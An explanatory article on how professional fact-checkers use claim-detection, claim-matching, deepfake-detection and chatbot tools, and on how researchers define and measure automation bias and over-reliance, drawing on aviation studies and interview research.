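# How fact-checkers rely on automated tools, and the risk of automation bias

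## What do fact-checkers use automated tools for, and what is automation bias?

Fact-checking means testing public claims against evidence and publishing the result. It grew out of journalism and became a distinct occupation over about the past twenty years. Some fact-checkers work inside news organisations and verify their colleagues' copy before publication. Others work for independent organisations such as Snopes and Full Fact, and check claims that politicians, news reports and social media users have already made public. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports 439 independent projects in 111 countries as of May 2024.

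Fact-checkers now use software for part of their work, and software is sometimes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. This matters for fact-checkers because searching for and weighing evidence is most of their job.

### The four steps of a fact-check

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in mid-2024 and divided their work into four steps: choosing a claim, finding evidence, deciding a verdict and writing it up. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, found that AI researchers usually recognise four core stages, while other literature uses different numbers and names. They argued for adding three more stages, but four are enough to show where fact-checkers use automated tools.

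Fact-checkers find claims in trending posts, reader tips, speeches and debates, and editors choose those that evidence could settle. Two kinds of software help with this step. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking from speech, text or social media, and claim matching links a new claim to an existing fact-check.

Searching for evidence is the core of the job, and the interviewees wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics, or the original video rather than a news story about it. In this search, fact-checkers use tools that estimate where a photograph was taken, recognise faces or identify automated accounts. They also use chatbots and search assistants, which run searches and return selected or summarised sources.

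The verdict may be true, false, something in between, or "unverifiable", and in many organisations colleagues and editors must agree to it. The main tools at this step are deepfake detectors, which estimate whether AI made or altered an image, video or recording. The interviewees used one called Hive Moderation, which returns a judgement with a percentage. Researchers have also built systems that predict a verdict on a written claim, though the interviewees doubted that software could do this.

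The published article sets out the claim, the verdict and the evidence, with enough links for a reader to retrace the work. Several interviewees used ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot to edit and summarise their text at this stage.

A tool's mistake has different consequences at different steps of fact-checking. An editor can question a wrong verdict in a draft, but if a claim detector fails to flag an important claim, there may be no draft to review.

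### Where the idea came from

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, airlines put computers in the cockpit to reduce human error, and psychologists began to ask how the computers affected pilots' own monitoring. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulator study from 1992 in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of these pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

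Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, named automation bias and ran the first systematic experiments on it. The term appeared in the subtitle of a 1996 NASA Ames paper they wrote with colleagues, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Two years later, *Automation Bias*, their study with colleagues of pilots flying simulated scenarios, defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this account, people follow the machine because doing so saves effort, whatever they believe about its quality.

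In a 1997 review, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the *use* of automation from its *misuse*, *disuse* and *abuse*. Misuse is over-reliance that leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, which they traced largely to false alarms. Designers often forget how rare the condition an alarm should detect is, and people soon ignore an alarm that is mostly false. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people left to supervise it.

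Unlike Mosier and Skitka, a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) attributed automation bias to overtrust, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. On this account, people follow the machine because they think it is more capable than it is. If so, telling fact-checkers how often a detector fails should help. But if people follow the machine to save effort, as Mosier and Skitka proposed, a fact-checker may know the failure rate and still not open the original source at the end of a long shift.

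Jovchevski and colleagues build on this to distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which a person never consults contrary evidence that was easy to reach, from a strong form, in which the person sees the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. A fact-checker would show the weak form by accepting a claim-matching tool's suggestion without opening the earlier article, and the strong form by publishing a chatbot's answer after seeing that official statistics contradict it. Both forms require accessible contrary evidence, so someone who follows a wrong tool when nothing available contradicts it has made an error without showing bias. The same may hold for someone whose workload left no reasonable chance to check. This condition matters in newsrooms, where deadlines are short and some claims have no accessible evidence.

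### The errors, with examples

Suppose a minister says in a televised debate that hospital waiting lists have fallen by a third in two years, but official figures show they have risen. This example can illustrate all the main terms.

- An *omission error* is missing something because the tool did not flag it. The claim detector monitoring the debate passes over the minister's sentence, the fact-checker works only from the list of flagged statements, and the claim goes unchecked.
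- A *commission error* is acting on a tool's output when it is wrong. A search assistant retrieves figures for a different period and labels the claim "supported", and the fact-checker rates it true.
- *Over-reliance* is doing worse with a wrong tool output than one would have done with no tool. Fact-checkers without the assistant would have gone to the health ministry's tables and rated the claim false; with it, more of them rate the claim true.
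- *Under-reliance* is giving a wrong answer although the tool's output was right. The assistant finds the correct table and labels the claim "contradicted", but the fact-checker distrusts it, prefers a newspaper's summary, and rates the claim true.
- An *override* is a person's decision to reject or change what the tool suggested.

A high rate of overrides does not show that a newsroom supervises its tools well, because an override can be wrong. Rejecting the label "supported" would have prevented the commission error, but the under-reliance came from rejecting the label "contradicted".

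### How researchers measure over-reliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as something people do, as distinct from trust, which is an attitude. Measuring it takes items with known answers, some of which the tool gets wrong, and an unassisted baseline: how well comparable people do on the same items without the tool. The measure is then a subtraction, made only on the items where the tool is wrong:

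over-reliance = error rate with the tool − error rate without the tool

An invented example shows why the restriction to those items matters. Fact-checkers assess 100 claims, and the tool is wrong on 20 of them.

| | Tool wrong (20 claims) | Tool right (80 claims) | All 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without the tool | 6 (30%) | 16 (20%) | 22 |
| Errors with the tool | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) | 18 |
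| Change in error rate | +20 points | −10 points | −4 points |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, and a manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that the tool works. But on the claims where the tool is wrong, users' error rate rises from 30% to 50%, so over-reliance is 20 percentage points. The tool prevents eight errors and adds four. The overall gain hides the automation bias because the tool's correct outputs outnumber its wrong ones by four to one.

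If people kept the same error rates but the tool were wrong on a third of the claims, the added errors would cancel out the prevented ones and the gain would disappear. If the tool were wrong more often than that, its users would be less accurate than they were alone. Such an error rate is plausible for early systems. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation in which professional journalists judged that one proposed tool had classified only 59% of claims accurately. Current models may do much better on ordinary claims, but a tool's failures can still cluster in one language or one type of video, and an overall average hides that too.

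*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which she and her collaborators found the same pattern. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks: they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never did. The aid improved overall performance. Out of 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

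On six of the 100 events, however, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The subtraction above gives an over-reliance of about 38 points. On six other events, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed it an average of 3.92 times (about 65%).

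Skitka had no baseline for those commission errors, since a student without the aid could not follow its instructions. Fact-checking experiments can have one, because a person working without a tool can also call a false claim true. But they need claims with known answers. Many real claims are partly true, and two competent fact-checkers may reasonably rate the same one differently, so experimenters tend to need more clear-cut claims than a newsroom usually handles.

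Many researchers use another design, in which they ask each participant for an answer, show the tool's advice, and ask again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, defines over-reliance as changing a right answer after seeing wrong advice. This design shows when individuals change their minds, which a comparison between two groups cannot. But it also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and a fact-checker who starts with a detector's result has not done that. Another limitation for understanding fact-checkers is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

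A reported rate of over-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing how it was defined, because different definitions can give very different numbers. In the example, the tool is wrong on 20 claims. Suppose that every verdict is either true or false, and that fact-checkers first answer 14 of these claims correctly, then switch to the tool's wrong answer on four. Older studies count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which gives ten out of 20, or 50%, including six errors made before the fact-checkers saw any advice. The measure in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) covers only cases where the person and the tool disagreed at first, which gives four out of 14, or 29%. The subtraction gives 20 points. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares such definitions and stresses the need to look at people's decisions both before and after the advice.

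### Why agreement and interviews are not enough

Counting how often people agree with a tool overstates automation bias, because the count includes answers they would have reached anyway and mistakes the tool helped them correct. In the example, again with only true and false as verdicts, assisted fact-checkers agree with the tool on 82 of the 100 claims, with both right on 72 and both wrong on ten. Unassisted fact-checkers, who have never seen the tool's output, match it on 70, so most of the agreement comes from reaching the same answer independently. Of the 12 additional agreements, eight are corrections and four are new errors.

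*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves cases without initial disagreement out of its measure of appropriate reliance because they do not clearly show whether the person relied on the system. A fact-checker who reads the primary source before confirming a correct verdict leaves the same record as one who clicks "accept" without reading anything. As Raees and Papangelis point out, people who simply comply with an accurate system will also score well, so good results do not show that anyone was checking. To tell the two fact-checkers apart, a researcher has to see what they do when the tool is wrong, or record which sources they opened.

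Interviews cannot fill the gap, because a person who has made an omission error usually does not know it and so cannot report it. Most of the evidence about professionals comes from interviews, which are a good way to learn which tools fact-checkers use, what they distrust and what they would like to have. Warren and colleagues list the subjectivity of self-reported data among the limits of their study.

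People's opinions of a tool don't reliably predict how they use it. The aided students in Skitka's experiment estimated that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, but they still followed its wrong instructions about two times in three. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a sharper contrast among professional pilots in a separate simulation. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

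## When do fact-checkers say they trust, check or override a tool?

Fact-checkers say their trust in a tool depends on the task. Most accept its suggestions about which claims to check without asking how it chose them. When a tool cites evidence, they say they open the sources. They do not want software to decide whether a claim is true.

These accounts come mainly from four interview studies. Warren and colleagues asked each participant to talk through a claim they had recently worked on, the tools they had used at each step, and how they thought those tools worked. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) has a larger and more recent sample and focuses on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024) draws on interviews with staff at the four independent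 fact-checking organisations in the Nordic countries. *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (Wolfe and Mitra, 2024) is the largest of the four studies, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it records reactions to the models of 2023.

| Study | Professionals | Where they worked | Interview dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 10 | Five continents | June–July 2024 |
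| Bozkurt and colleagues | 29, from 28 organisations | 41 countries | May–September 2025 |
| Dierickx and colleagues | 17, from 4 organisations | Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | Spring 2022 and winter 2023–24 |
| Wolfe and Mitra | 38, from 29 organisations | 19 countries | October 2023–January 2024 |

### What they accept and what they check

Six of the ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed used software to monitor social media or debates for claims. Most gave little thought to how it worked, though some had theories about which phrases it picked up. They liked that it saved time and found claims they might have missed. They didn't worry much about a mistake by one tool because they had others to compare it with. The researchers describe claim detection as a relatively low-stakes task.

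That is a fair description of false alarms, which a fact-checker can see and discard. It fits missed claims less well, because users see little evidence of them that would change their opinion of the tool.

Fact-checkers said they check evidence much more closely. An investigative journalist in the United States, speaking hypothetically, said she would click through to each source a tool gave her for a fact-check to make sure it "says what the AI says it says". Six of the ten had had bad experiences asking chatbots for evidence. A journalist in Ukraine, for example, tested ChatGPT with questions about the country's public figures and got wrong answers. Some found chatbots more useful for sorting through documents they already had, where they could compare the output with the original.

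All 38 of Wolfe and Mitra's participants called human review of AI-generated content non-negotiable. Checking made some uses pointless. One participant said it was "just as quick" for the team to find an answer themselves, since they would double-check the chatbot's answer anyway. A Norwegian fact-checker told Dierickx and colleagues that checking for hallucinations, the false content that these models sometimes invent, would create a lot of extra work. Someone who finds the checking too slow can either stop using the tool or stop checking. Interviewees readily report giving up a tool but have good reason not to mention skipping checks.

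Reviewing a tool's output also cannot reveal everything the tool left out. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants used a model to write search queries, often in languages the fact-checker did not speak. Another received an email every six hours with ChatGPT's summary of the main narratives in 200 headlines from websites known for misinformation. An editor who carefully reads the finished article will not notice a missing search term or a narrative that the summary omitted.

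Interviewees were most sceptical about automated verdicts. They told Warren and colleagues that reaching a verdict takes cultural and social knowledge, and that many claims are not simply true or false. A year later, Bozkurt and colleagues reported a similar view. Their participants used generative AI for tasks ranging from asking a chatbot questions to building chatbots for the public, but they treated language models as assistants in a process that people lead.

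*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), a companion paper based on the same interviews, quotes one participant as saying that AI alone "should not decide what is true or false". The participant was asked about X's plan to have language models write Community Notes, the short notes that users attach to misleading posts, so the answer is better evidence of what fact-checkers think platforms should do than of how they treat the tools they use themselves.

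The stakes explain only part of what fact-checkers accept from a tool. A wrong label on a video can ruin a published fact-check, and several of Warren and colleagues' participants considered deepfake detectors unreliable, but they used them anyway because manipulation is increasingly hard to see. The researchers note that searching for evidence is also far from low-stakes, but it is so laborious that fact-checkers were willing to use several tools for it without much explanation. Fact-checkers seem to accept more when the alternative is slow or when they have no good alternative, and these are the conditions in which a wrong output is hardest to catch.

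### Reasons for overriding

The interviews mostly yield reasons for doubting an output, with few accounts of a particular decision to reject one. Five reasons recur.

Fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study doubted a detector's result when it conflicted with their feeling that "something is off" about an image or video. They then tried other detectors or looked for a better copy of the file. When the result matched their intuition, they became more confident. An Indian fact-checker, for example, described being about 50% sure that something was AI-generated, and more confident once the tool indicated the same.

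If fact-checkers recheck only the outputs that conflict with their hunches, they can miss cases where the hunch and the tool are both wrong. For example, a fact-checker might suspect that a genuine video is fake because heavy compression makes it look strange. If the detector also wrongly labels it fake, nothing prompts further checking. Experience may also become a less reliable guide. The same Indian fact-checker pointed out that the extra fingers and waxy skin that used to give away AI images had become much less common.

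Some fact-checkers also distrust output they can't trace to a source. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants found ChatGPT's output largely unusable because it made up sources. The same participant and one other said that 90% accuracy was not enough for a fact-checker, and a third said that a fact-checking organisation struggles to recover from a big mistake. Models improved considerably afterwards, but Bozkurt and colleagues' participants still reported hallucinations and difficulty tracing sources in 2025.

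Fact-checkers also doubt tools that handle their language or accent badly. Five of the ten people in Warren and colleagues' study worked with languages other than English and said that many tools were less reliable in those languages, if they worked at all. A Nigerian journalist said that most tools could not understand his accent in English, while an Argentine fact-checker praised a transcription tool that Argentinians had made. Poor handling of a language or accent seems a better reason for doubt than a hunch, because users know about the weakness in advance and can compare a transcript with the recording. But someone who learned in 2024 that a tool failed on Nigerian English may keep rejecting its transcripts after it has improved, which would be under-reliance.

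Confidence scores cause doubt when fact-checkers cannot interpret them. Four participants did not understand how tools calculated the scores or how to read them. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" One participant said that a bare figure of 70% would make him more sceptical, whereas the Indian fact-checker found scores reassuring. The three people who found numerical scores unhelpful were the three who worked in Poland, so this complaint may partly reflect local practice.

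The last reason is that readers could not reproduce the result. A Polish fact-checker said that her organisation did not use paid AI-recognition tools because readers should be able to run the same check. Participants in Nigeria and India also valued free tools for this reason, although both had trouble affording paid ones too. This is a reason to refuse a tool in advance rather than to override one of its outputs. Because it is unrelated to accuracy, an organisation that follows it may choose a weaker detector over a better one. Free access also doesn't guarantee that readers can reproduce a result. Bozkurt and colleagues' participants mentioned the uncertainty of probabilistic outputs. A language model can answer the same question differently the next time, so a reader who repeats the query may get another result.

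### Searches, sources and warrants

Fact-checkers want tools to document results the way fact-checkers do. A Polish fact-checker, P3 in Warren and colleagues' study, said his readers should be able to trace every step, down to the website, the database and the page number. Eight of the ten participants said an automated fact-check must provide its sources. They also wanted to know what the tool had searched and how it had chosen its evidence. An American journalist suggested that a tool could report that it had searched all of a person's tweets from the past 12 months and then filtered them by certain keywords.

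This is a demand for an explanation of the search rather than the model. The same journalist had used a claim-detection tool whose makers linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She appreciated the openness but could not understand the paper, and thought no other journalist would either. Seven participants did want to know where a system came from and what data its developers had trained it on, partly to judge which languages and regions it would handle badly.

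P3 also wanted to know the reasons for a tool's uncertainty. He imagined a tool giving a confidence score of only 70% because its evidence came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. A fact-checker could look into the scientist's record, but could do nothing with the score alone.

He said that beliefs people get from AI tools may have a justification, but "they do not have a warrant". Philosophers use both words in several ways, but one reading that fits his other remarks is that a justification is a reason for believing something, while a warrant is what entitles a person to rely on that reason. Suppose a detector labels a video 99% likely to be AI-generated, and the video is in fact fake. The fact-checker has a reason to call it fake, but because the detector is opaque, she cannot tell whether its output depended on a sign of manipulation or on something irrelevant, such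 as the video's compression.

A detector's track record is hard to apply to a new video because forgery methods keep changing, which makes it difficult to know which past videos count as similar. One could argue that a detector that had been right on 99% of similar videos deserves the same trust as a thermometer, which people rely on without knowing how it works. Even then, readers would have to take the result on trust, which would not satisfy P3's rule about readers.

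The participants disagreed about how closely an explanation must match what happened inside the tool. Three wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if they did not represent the tool's inner workings. The American journalist worried that a tool might hallucinate its methodology. This matters more when a fact-checker cannot easily check the explanation herself. If a detector points to a one-second clip in which a speaker's lips move wrongly, she can watch the clip, however it was selected. But she cannot confirm a search assistant's report that it went through a year of tweets without repeating the search, so she needs the report to be accurate.

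Fact-checkers do use tools that fall short of these demands. Dierickx and colleagues concluded that opacity made Nordic fact-checkers cautious but did not determine whether they adopted a tool. For instance, the manager of the Danish organisation described working from a feed of posts that Facebook's algorithm selected for checking, and wondered how the algorithm worked and whether it learned from his team's ratings.

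### Written rules

Some organisations make these decisions for their staff. The Danish organisation in Dierickx and colleagues' study does not allow staff to gather evidence with generative AI, and uses ChatGPT mainly to translate emails and improve text. But Norwegian fact-checkers used ChatGPT for preliminary data analysis, and some used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find sources.

At the 2026 conference of the German Society for Journalism and Communication Studies (DGPuK), researchers presented a wider comparison of interviews with fact-checkers and the written guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. They found "no fundamental discrepancy" between practice and guidelines, according to Fengler (2026) in *Fact-checking*, a report on the panel. The guidelines require human oversight, accountability and openness about the use of AI, and many prohibit the automated production of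 content. The interviewees also insisted that people must take responsibility for everything they publish. They considered tools for detecting AI-generated content unreliable and found results such as "60–70% AI-generated" hard to communicate.

Guidelines and interviews agree, so fact-checkers evidently know and endorse their organisations' rules, which are similar enough across organisations to suggest a professional standard. But this comparison relies on what fact-checkers told interviewers they do. Two organisations could have the same guidelines and give the same interviews even if staff at one opened every source and staff at the other opened only half.

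### How far to believe the accounts

The samples are small and self-selected. Warren and colleagues received 31 genuine expressions of interest and more than 200 spurious ones, and interviewed ten people. Wolfe and Mitra sent unsolicited emails to 60 organisations and got interviews at 14. They found their other participants through contacts, referrals and a mailing list. People who volunteer an hour to discuss AI have probably thought about it more than their colleagues have.

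Bozkurt and colleagues narrowed their sample further, as they describe in *Participant demographics, data collection, and limitations* (2026), an appendix to the companion paper. Participants had to use generative AI at work and be employed by a signatory of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which requires signatories to pass an independent check on their non-partisanship, transparency and methods. This excluded anyone who refuses to use generative AI and organisations with looser standards. Only two of the 29 participants had more than ten years' experience. The researchers found many candidates through grant records and conference programmes, which favour organisations already active in AI.

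The four studies agree on most points, but they are not fully independent. Three recruited through IFCN channels and interviewed only in English, so they drew on much the same international community and may have sampled some of the same organisations. Warren and colleagues report that no new themes emerged after eight interviews. This suggests that they had heard the main kinds of answer, but it does not show how common each answer is in the profession or whether the answers are accurate.

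Many of the Nordic fact-checkers did not know which of their everyday tools contained AI, so they could not have described their reliance on it accurately. Dierickx and colleagues say they studied perceptions rather than the tools' effectiveness, and did not examine in depth how people used AI in their workflows. Their second round, on generative AI, consisted of six interviews of four to 12 minutes each.

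Fact-checkers also have an interest in describing themselves as in control. Their authority rests on having checked things themselves, and Fengler notes that insisting on human responsibility is also a way of defending that authority. A Norwegian fact-checker gave another motive, saying he was "pretty much against automation" because it would take away his job. The Polish director told Warren and colleagues of "a sense of pride in not using these kinds of tools", referring to objections that ChatGPT uses journalists' work without payment. Where using a tool carries a stigma, people may understate how much they use it. Few employees would admit in front of a manager that they sometimes skip the checks, and seven of Wolfe and Mitra's 30 interviews included more than one participant, typically a manager and someone from the technical or investigative staff.

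For this reason, the less flattering remarks deserve more weight than the general assurances. The Indian fact-checker had nothing to gain by saying that a detector's agreement made him more confident, and neither did the participant who called it "tempting" to use generative AI to speed up work. Both remarks describe situations in which automation bias could arise, but neither shows that it did.

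### What an override log would show

An override log would record each output a tool gave, what the fact-checker opened before deciding, and whether the decision followed the output. Researchers could use it to see how often fact-checkers open the sources a tool cites, and whether they do so less often near a deadline. They could also test the reasons fact-checkers give for doubting a tool. If fact-checkers are more careful in languages a tool handles badly, they should reject more of its outputs in Hausa than in English, and the outputs they reject should more often be wrong.

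The log would need an independent verdict on each claim to show whether an override was correct. Measuring over-reliance would also require a baseline of decisions made without the tool, which an organisation could create by withholding the tool's output on a random share of claims. Interviews would still help explain why people made the decisions in the log.

No fact-checking organisation or tool developer seems to have published a log of this kind. New studies still rely on interviews. *Mapping AI uses and perceptions in fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe* (Cuartielles, 2026) draws on 20 interviews in five countries. A few researchers have watched fact-checkers at work. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) is an ethnographic study of 35 fact-checkers and editors at one European institution. The researchers returned three times over two years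 to learn about their practices, attitudes and working relationships.

*Fact-Checking Automation* (Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche, 2024) combines observation with five interviews at Full Fact in Britain and the Duke Reporters' Lab in the United States. The Duke team built Squash, which matches statements in live debates to earlier fact-checks. A journalist filters the matches before the audience sees them. Each time, the journalist either accepts or overrides the tool's match, so a system like Squash could log these decisions with little extra work.

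*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) logged the order in which 22 people, apparently not professional fact-checkers, used AI and manual tools to check 131 claims in data-driven news articles. Nine people followed the most common strategy, consulting the AI first and then confirming its answer manually. Six worked manually first and used the AI as a supplement, and one never used it for verification. People in both of the larger groups could truthfully tell an interviewer that they double-check, but the log shows that, of the two, only the second group began looking at the evidence before seeing the AI's answer.

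## What happens when a tool flags a claim or matches it to an earlier fact-check?

Claim detection and claim matching usually happen before a fact-checker starts looking for evidence. A fact-checker can compare a wrong match with the new claim and reject it, but an existing fact-check that the matcher misses is as hard to notice as a claim that the detector misses.

### How claim matching works

Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) defines two claims as matching if they have the same truth conditions, so that no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, use a more practical definition, in which two messages match if one fact-check can serve both. Software cannot easily test for either of these directly, so most matchers measure how similar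 two texts are:

1. A language model turns the new message into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they share few words or are in different languages.
2. The matcher compares this vector with the stored vectors of earlier fact-checks. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common.
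3. The matcher ranks the fact-checks by their scores.
4. It drops every fact-check that scores below a threshold.
5. A person looks at what remains and confirms or rejects each match.

Many systems run a quick keyword search first to reduce the number of comparisons. In *Automated Claim Matching with Large Language Models*, Choi and Ferrara (2023) searched in the opposite direction, from 1,225 false claims about COVID-19 to tweets that repeated them. For each claim, they used a keyword search to retrieve 1,000 tweets from a collection of about 87 million, then used cosine similarity to select the closest one.

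Crowd workers judged how each tweet related to its claim. In 64.6% of the pairs, one statement implied the other. The two contradicted each other in 5.6%, and in the remaining 29.8% neither implied or contradicted the other. More than a third of the best-scoring pairs were therefore not matches. The researchers kept the closest tweet for each claim however low its score, so requiring a minimum score would probably have removed some of the mismatches.

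### How near-matches go wrong

Similarity scores reflect the meaning of a whole text, but a match can depend on a single word. Full Fact gives the example of two sentences saying that inflation fell to 2%, one attributing the statement to Boris Johnson and the other to Emmanuel Macron. The sentences are almost identical, but whether Johnson said it has no bearing on whether Macron did. Kazemi and colleagues' data include two nearly identical messages warning of a fake picture, one about India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the other about the cricketer Virat Kohli.

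Matching is harder when a claim's truth depends on its date. According to Full Fact, the claim "inflation is 2.5%" had been true in the UK in five months of the previous ten years. A fact-check from one month can therefore give the wrong verdict on the same sentence in another month. No similarity threshold would separate the two claims, because their wording is identical.

Two messages can match only partially because they give different places or numbers. In another of Kazemi and colleagues' pairs, one message says that troops are coming to Mumbai for a curfew of seven days to two weeks, while the other announces a ten-day military lockdown of Mumbai and Pune. A fact-check showing that no military lockdown was planned would apply to both, but one that only corrected the number of days would not.

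In some matches, one claim implies the other but not the reverse. If inflation is "exactly 2.9%", it is also "about 3%". But a fact-check that rates "exactly 2.9%" false because the real figure is 3.1% does not show that "about 3%" is false.

A message that negates a fact-checked claim can need the opposite verdict. One false claim in Choi and Ferrara's study was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. A message saying that vaccinated people do *not* emit Bluetooth signals shares almost all its words with that claim. If a fact-checker confirms the match, the sender will be told that a correct statement is false.

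Current language models can probably spot a changed name or a negation when given both texts. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) lists finding earlier fact-checks among the tasks that researchers now give such models. But as Kazemi and colleagues point out, checking every possible pair this way takes too many comparisons at scale, so vectors still tend to produce the shortlist. A better model can remove false matches from that shortlist, but it cannot add a fact-check that the vectors missed or tell which month an undated message refers to.

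### Where to set the threshold

Meedan, a technology non-profit, makes Check, software that fact-checking organisations use to manage incoming messages. Users set a minimum similarity between 0% and 100%, and Check automatically links any two items whose similarity reaches that minimum (Meedan, 2020).

In an invented example, an organisation receives 2,000 messages, and earlier fact-checks already answer 600 of them. At the first threshold, the matcher correctly matches 480 of those 600 and wrongly matches 70 of the other 1,400. The second column shows what might happen at a lower threshold.

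| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fact-checks found (of 600) | 480 | 540 |
| Existing fact-checks missed | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong matches (of 1,400) | 70 | 210 |
| Suggestions to review | 550 | 750 |
| Suggestions that are correct | 87% | 72% |

At the original threshold, staff who confirm every suggestion attach 70 wrong verdicts (commission errors), and staff who treat every unmatched message as new overlook 120 existing fact-checks (omission errors). Careful review of the suggestions can prevent all of the commission errors but none of the omission errors, because the overlooked fact-checks were never suggested. Someone searching by hand for fact-checks of the 1,450 unmatched messages would find one for only about one message in 12.

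Lowering the threshold adds 200 suggestions, of which 60 are correct. This may be worthwhile if reviewers stay careful, but if they confirm every match, the number of wrong verdicts triples. The best threshold depends on how carefully reviewers check matches, so an organisation that has not measured this has to guess where to set it.

The effect of a matching error also depends on what the organisation does with matches. A missed match usually means duplicated work or a slower answer. Full Fact uses matches to ask journalists and politicians to correct claims they have repeated, so a wrong match could lead it to ask them to correct a true statement. On a typical day it may compare 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences, and it expects only a few real matches. If its matcher wrongly matched one sentence in 1,000, staff would have to find the few real matches among as many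 as 100 false ones.

Meedan also helps organisations run tiplines, phone numbers to which WhatsApp users can forward suspicious messages. Meedan says users get an immediate response if there is a close match. This leaves no time for a person to confirm the match first. *Check uses automation to improve fact-checking during elections*, an article about the software, warns that automation can spread a fact-checker's mistake, because everyone who sends in a similar message receives the same verdict.

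### When a search finds nothing

Fact-checkers can also look for earlier work themselves with Google Fact Check, a search engine for published fact-checks. In *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?*, Yang, Christensen and colleagues (2024) tested it in December 2022 with 1,000 false COVID-19 claims. The claims came from a collection of published fact-checks, so each had already been checked. The search returned no results for 842 of them.

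Three members of the research team judged the tool's 289 results in English and rated 94.46% of them relevant. A user who found the results fairly reliable might also have taken an empty result to mean that nobody had checked the claim. But 842 times, the tool returned nothing for a claim that had already been checked.

The researchers suggest that many fact-checks were missing because publishers choose whether to add ClaimReview, the tags that make a fact-check visible to the search engine. Results also depended on how a claim was worded. On 21 topics, the collection contained the same claim in different words. For eight of these topics, the versions had no results in common, so it makes sense to rephrase a search before giving up.

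These figures are four years old, and there seems to be no newer test of the same kind. The researchers also used Google's programming interface, which did not always give the same results as the website in their early trials.

One of their results shows how a person can accept a near-match. The original claim was that people should wear a surgical mask with the coloured side out if they are sick, and with the white side out to avoid becoming sick. The search returned a fact-check of a different claim, that people should *always* wear disposable masks with the coloured side out, which it rated "true". Two of the three team members accepted this as relevant. A fact-checker who made the same mistake could have rated the original claim true based on a fact-check that contradicts it. This is a single case, and the team members were researchers rather than professional fact-checkers, but they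 had instructions for judging relevance and did not have to keep up with a broadcast.

### What happened when people reviewed matches

The most detailed first-hand account of human review comes from the Duke Reporters' Lab's work on Squash, which Adair (2021) describes in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*. Google's software turned speech into text, and ClaimBuster, a claim detector from the University of Texas at Arlington, selected the sentences worth checking. Squash then compared these with a database of published fact-checks and displayed a summary of any match on screen.

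Mistakes could occur at each step. The transcription software turned "The powerful storm that swept through Iowa" into a sentence about armpit sweat. In the first test, Squash matched Donald Trump's remark about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about the bureaucracy of getting a road permit, because both contained the word "years". A student project poster from Bass Connections (2019), a Duke research programme, put the accuracy of matching at 65–80% and concluded that it needed "humans in the loop".

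The team then built Gardener, a tool that let an editor choose the best of the suggested fact-checks or reject them all. Bill Adair and Mark Stencel, who ran the lab, wrote in Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020) that early results were promising. In another article a year later, Adair said that Gardener helped a lot. Neither article reports how many suggestions the editors rejected or how many wrong matches they let through.

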